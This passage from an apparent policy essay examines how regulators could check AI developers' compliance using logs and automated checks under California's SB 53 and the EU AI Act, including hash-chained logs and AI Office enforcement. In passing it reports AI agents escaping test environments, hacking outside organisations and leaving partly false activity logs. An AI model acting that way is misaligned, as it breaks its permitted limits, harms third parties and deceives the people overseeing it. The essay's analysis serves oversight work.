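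SB 53 does not require outside review. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a large developer's transparency report must disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)", so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. If there was a review, the entry should record which version of the model the reviewers tested, what else they could see, and who could change or block their report. A program could then find every release whose outside reviewers only read the company's own account.

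## What a passed or failed check proves

A check produces a list of violations, which may be empty, and somebody then has to decide what the list means. Suppose a program that tests California's 15-day rule reports that a developer discovered a critical safety incident on 10 July 2028 and had not reported it by 25 July. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What might have happened | Where an auditor could look |
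|---|---|---|
| Real breach | The company reported late or not at all | The state's record of the reports it received |
| Wrong rule | The encoder started the clock on the wrong event | The statute, and a lawyer's interpretation of it |
| Wrong mapping | A script labelled an ordinary software fault as a critical safety incident | The engineers' original notes |
| Late entry | Staff sent the report on 24 July but logged it on the 27th | The receipt for the report |

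The way violations cluster can help show whether they come from a wrong rule, a wrong mapping, late entries or a real breach. A wrong rule tends to flag every case of a certain kind, such as all those whose deadline falls on a Sunday. A wrong mapping will probably flag cases that share one type of log entry, and late entries often follow weekends and holidays. But companies can also break the law systematically, so a pattern only suggests where to look first.

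Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a company mishandled 20 of 10,000 access requests. If the check finds all 20 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,980, it reports about 120 violations, and only one in six is real.

### What a clean result leaves out

A passed check shows only that the recorded events, as staff labelled them, contain no violation under one reading of the law. Suppose a developer has 25 reportable incidents in a year. If 90 percent of them reach the log and staff label 80 percent of those correctly, the check covers 25 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 18 incidents and misses 7. If the developer reported all 18 on time, the check finds no violations, but the true compliance rate could be as low as 72 percent (18 out of 25). A rate near 72 percent is quite plausible, because an incident that nobody logged probably wasn't reported either.

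Perfect logging would raise the figure from 18 to 20, while perfect labelling would raise it to 22 or 23. Wrong labels are also easier to fix than missing entries, because an auditor can correct them by rereading the log.

The auditor doesn't know that there were 25 incidents, but can estimate the total from a second list. Suppose user complaints and press reports reveal 10 reportable incidents, and the check detected 7 of them. This suggests that the check detects about 70 percent of all incidents, so the 18 it detected would put the total at about 26. The estimate is rough because 10 incidents are a small sample, and it will be too low if staff are more likely to log the incidents that outsiders notice.

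On 9 October 2026 the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. The experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

The result also depends on how the encoder reads the law, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the intrusion into Hugging Face. The Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. Bot Mutiny recounts that an unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. An encoder who agreed with Scannell would exclude everything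 that began as a test, so the log would pass whatever the agents did, while one who agreed with the official would still have to check the company's duties.

### Intact logs and complete logs

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were made, and it is complete if it leaves nothing out. Most technical protections for logs address integrity. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a hash of the one before it. If somebody changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Correcting the stored hash changes the hash of entry 41, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry too.

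*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a logger for AI agents that uses a related structure, a Merkle tree. The logger combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the root, remains. An auditor who has the root can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries using a 448-byte proof (14 hashes of 32 bytes each). The prototype handled about 400 actions a second, or about 35 million a day, so this kind of protection need not be slow.

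Zhang's logger prevents AI agents from changing entries once it has stored them. But a person with full control of the computer could stop the logger, alter the stored entries and rebuild the whole tree. Zhang designed the system for people who run agents on their own machines. When a developer logs its own conduct, the developer has that full control, and its own compliance is in question.

A developer can reduce this problem by regularly depositing the root with an outsider. If it deposits a root on 1 August and later deletes an entry from 28 July, the rebuilt tree won't match the deposit. Zhang recommends publishing roots externally, along with special hardware, but has not built either into the system. The deposit still wouldn't help if the company had left the entry out in July:

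| Measure | What it can expose | What it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Later changes to a signed entry | Missing entries, or entries that were false from the start |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Altered or deleted entries, unless somebody rebuilds the log | Events that never entered the log |
| Root deposited with an outsider | Any change to entries from before the deposit | Events left out before the deposit |
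| Comparison with outside records | Missing entries for events that others noticed | Events that nobody outside noticed |

Of these measures, only comparison with outside records tests completeness. The others can preserve false entries. In the Hugging Face case, parts of the agents' activity logs were false, and hashing those logs would have proved only that nobody had changed them. Janssen concedes that the proposed criterion for useful logs has the same limit. It makes records legible but doesn't ensure that they are truthful, so a record can have all the necessary labels and links and still be incomplete, selective or dishonest.

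### Reasons to log less

A log that can prove a violation gives the company a reason not to keep it. Let F be the fine for a breach and M the fine for a missing log entry. Let p be the chance of a fine for the breach if the entry exists, q the chance if it doesn't, and r the chance that the authority notices the gap. A company that has broken the rule and cares only about fines will make the entry if:

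- r × M > (p − q) × F

Suppose logging a breach raises the company's chance of being fined for it from 10 to 60 percent. If the fine for a missing entry is the same size, the company expects to pay less by logging the breach only if the authority has a better than 50 percent chance of noticing the gap. If the fine for a missing entry is half as large, even certain detection only makes the company indifferent between logging the breach and leaving it out.

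For developers of general-purpose models, M is often zero, because the AI Act's logging articles cover only high-risk systems. A developer risks a fine if it hides an existing log from the Commission, but not for never having kept one, as long as it has the documentation that Chapter V requires.

Companies also have good reasons to keep logs. Engineers need them to find faults and intrusions, and an accused company may need them to defend itself. Companies are therefore less likely to switch off a log than to make subtler changes, such as calling an incident an "anomaly" or discussing it by telephone. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI developers do this. Authorities could weaken the incentive by reducing fines for breaches that a company finds in its own logs and reports promptly.

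### Who holds the evidence

The company that built a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documents required by Articles 53 and 55 and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Refusing to answer can also lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

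If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may also do so to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts and request the source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to the model's weights and the computers that run it, and can include everything the company's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access. An auditor who later finds a gap in the log for the days of that access would need to know about the Commission's order before suspecting the company.

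An evaluation shows what a model can do at the time of the test. It can't show whether staff tested an earlier version before its release, so the AI Office still depends on records for questions about past conduct. For high-risk systems, Article 21, as reproduced by AGORA, requires providers to give authorities access to automatic logs, but only those under the provider's control. Article 91 is broad enough to cover a model developer's logs, if they exist, but it applies only to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission might therefore have to ask the victim of an attack to share its logs voluntarily.

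The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. These channels could supply some of the outside records needed to test completeness.

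Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

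The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest how little it could find out on its own. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

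The AI Office has few people for this work. It employs more than 140, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that uses the new powers at 36. If 40 people supervise the 5 to 15 companies that the drafters of the code of practice had in mind, there are roughly three to eight people per company. For comparison, METR spent 11 weeks assessing a single question at Anthropic.

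In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. Supporters of the letter included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Uuk summarises it, the letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The letter is right to ask for capacity, because Articles 91 and 92 already give the Commission most of the legal power it needs, but it has so few staff that it can check only a few claims at a time.

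### Three uses of a check

How good a check has to be depends on what somebody wants to do with the result:

| | Internal early warning | Evidence for an auditor | Grounds for a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Stricter than the law, with the company's own deadlines | Every reasonable reading of the law | The reading that a court is likely to accept |
| Log | Fast, even if some entries need correcting later | Intact, with some test of completeness | Original records of known origin, supported by outside evidence |
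| Human review | Staff look into each alert quickly | The auditor examines the violations and a sample of the passes | Lawyers and technical experts verify every fact, and the company can reply |
| Worst error | Missing a real problem | Treating a clean result as proof of compliance | Fining a company that complied |

In the hypothetical California example, the report of 26 July 2028 was late if the 15 days started with the evidence and on time if they started with the classification. An early-warning rule that allows three days for review and ten for reporting would have alerted the company before either deadline. An auditor could give both verdicts and explain the difference, but to impose a penalty, the state would have to establish when the company discovered the incident.

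Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission must send a developer of a general-purpose model its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it can impose a fine. The company can also ask to see the file. If the findings relied on a formal check, the company could dispute the rule, the mapping or the log, so the Commission should be ready to explain all three. The Commission needs less evidence to take urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, because these require only a prima facie finding of an infringement. A failed check might contribute to that finding even if it could not yet support a fine.

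A pass isn't necessarily final either. The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

Using one log for all three purposes creates a conflict. An early-warning system works best if staff record every doubt, but they will be less willing to do so if each doubt could later support a fine. One compromise might be to protect an entry from use in penalty cases only if the company investigated the doubt within a set time. Protecting every entry would go too far, because a record of staff noticing a danger and ignoring it may be the best evidence of a serious breach.

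### The case for machine-readable records

If the law required developers to keep certain records in a standard format, the AI Office could count incidents without writing to each company, compare companies, and rerun a check when a court reinterprets a rule. Encoders would also have less mapping to do, because every company would use the same names for the same events. M would no longer be zero, because a missing entry would itself be a violation.

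One objection is that a standard format fixes its categories in advance, so one designed in 2024 might have had no field for an agent that escapes its test environment. Companies would also learn which labels trigger an investigation and avoid using them. Detailed records of tests and security failures would be valuable to thieves, and records of how people use a model could expose private conversations. Small developers would pay proportionally more to comply. Officials might also trust a clean result too readily, as Tao and colleagues feared users of the public compliance checkers would.

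These objections are strongest against a duty to record everything. A narrower duty could cover five kinds of event: model releases, modifications, evaluations, discoveries of incidents and reports to an authority. Each entry would need a date, a model version and a link to the underlying documents, and the company would regularly deposit a root with the AI Office. Most frontier developers probably record much of this already, so the extra cost should be modest. Someone who knows what happened should describe each incident in free text, because fixed categories would leave out details that a reviewer needs to classify it.
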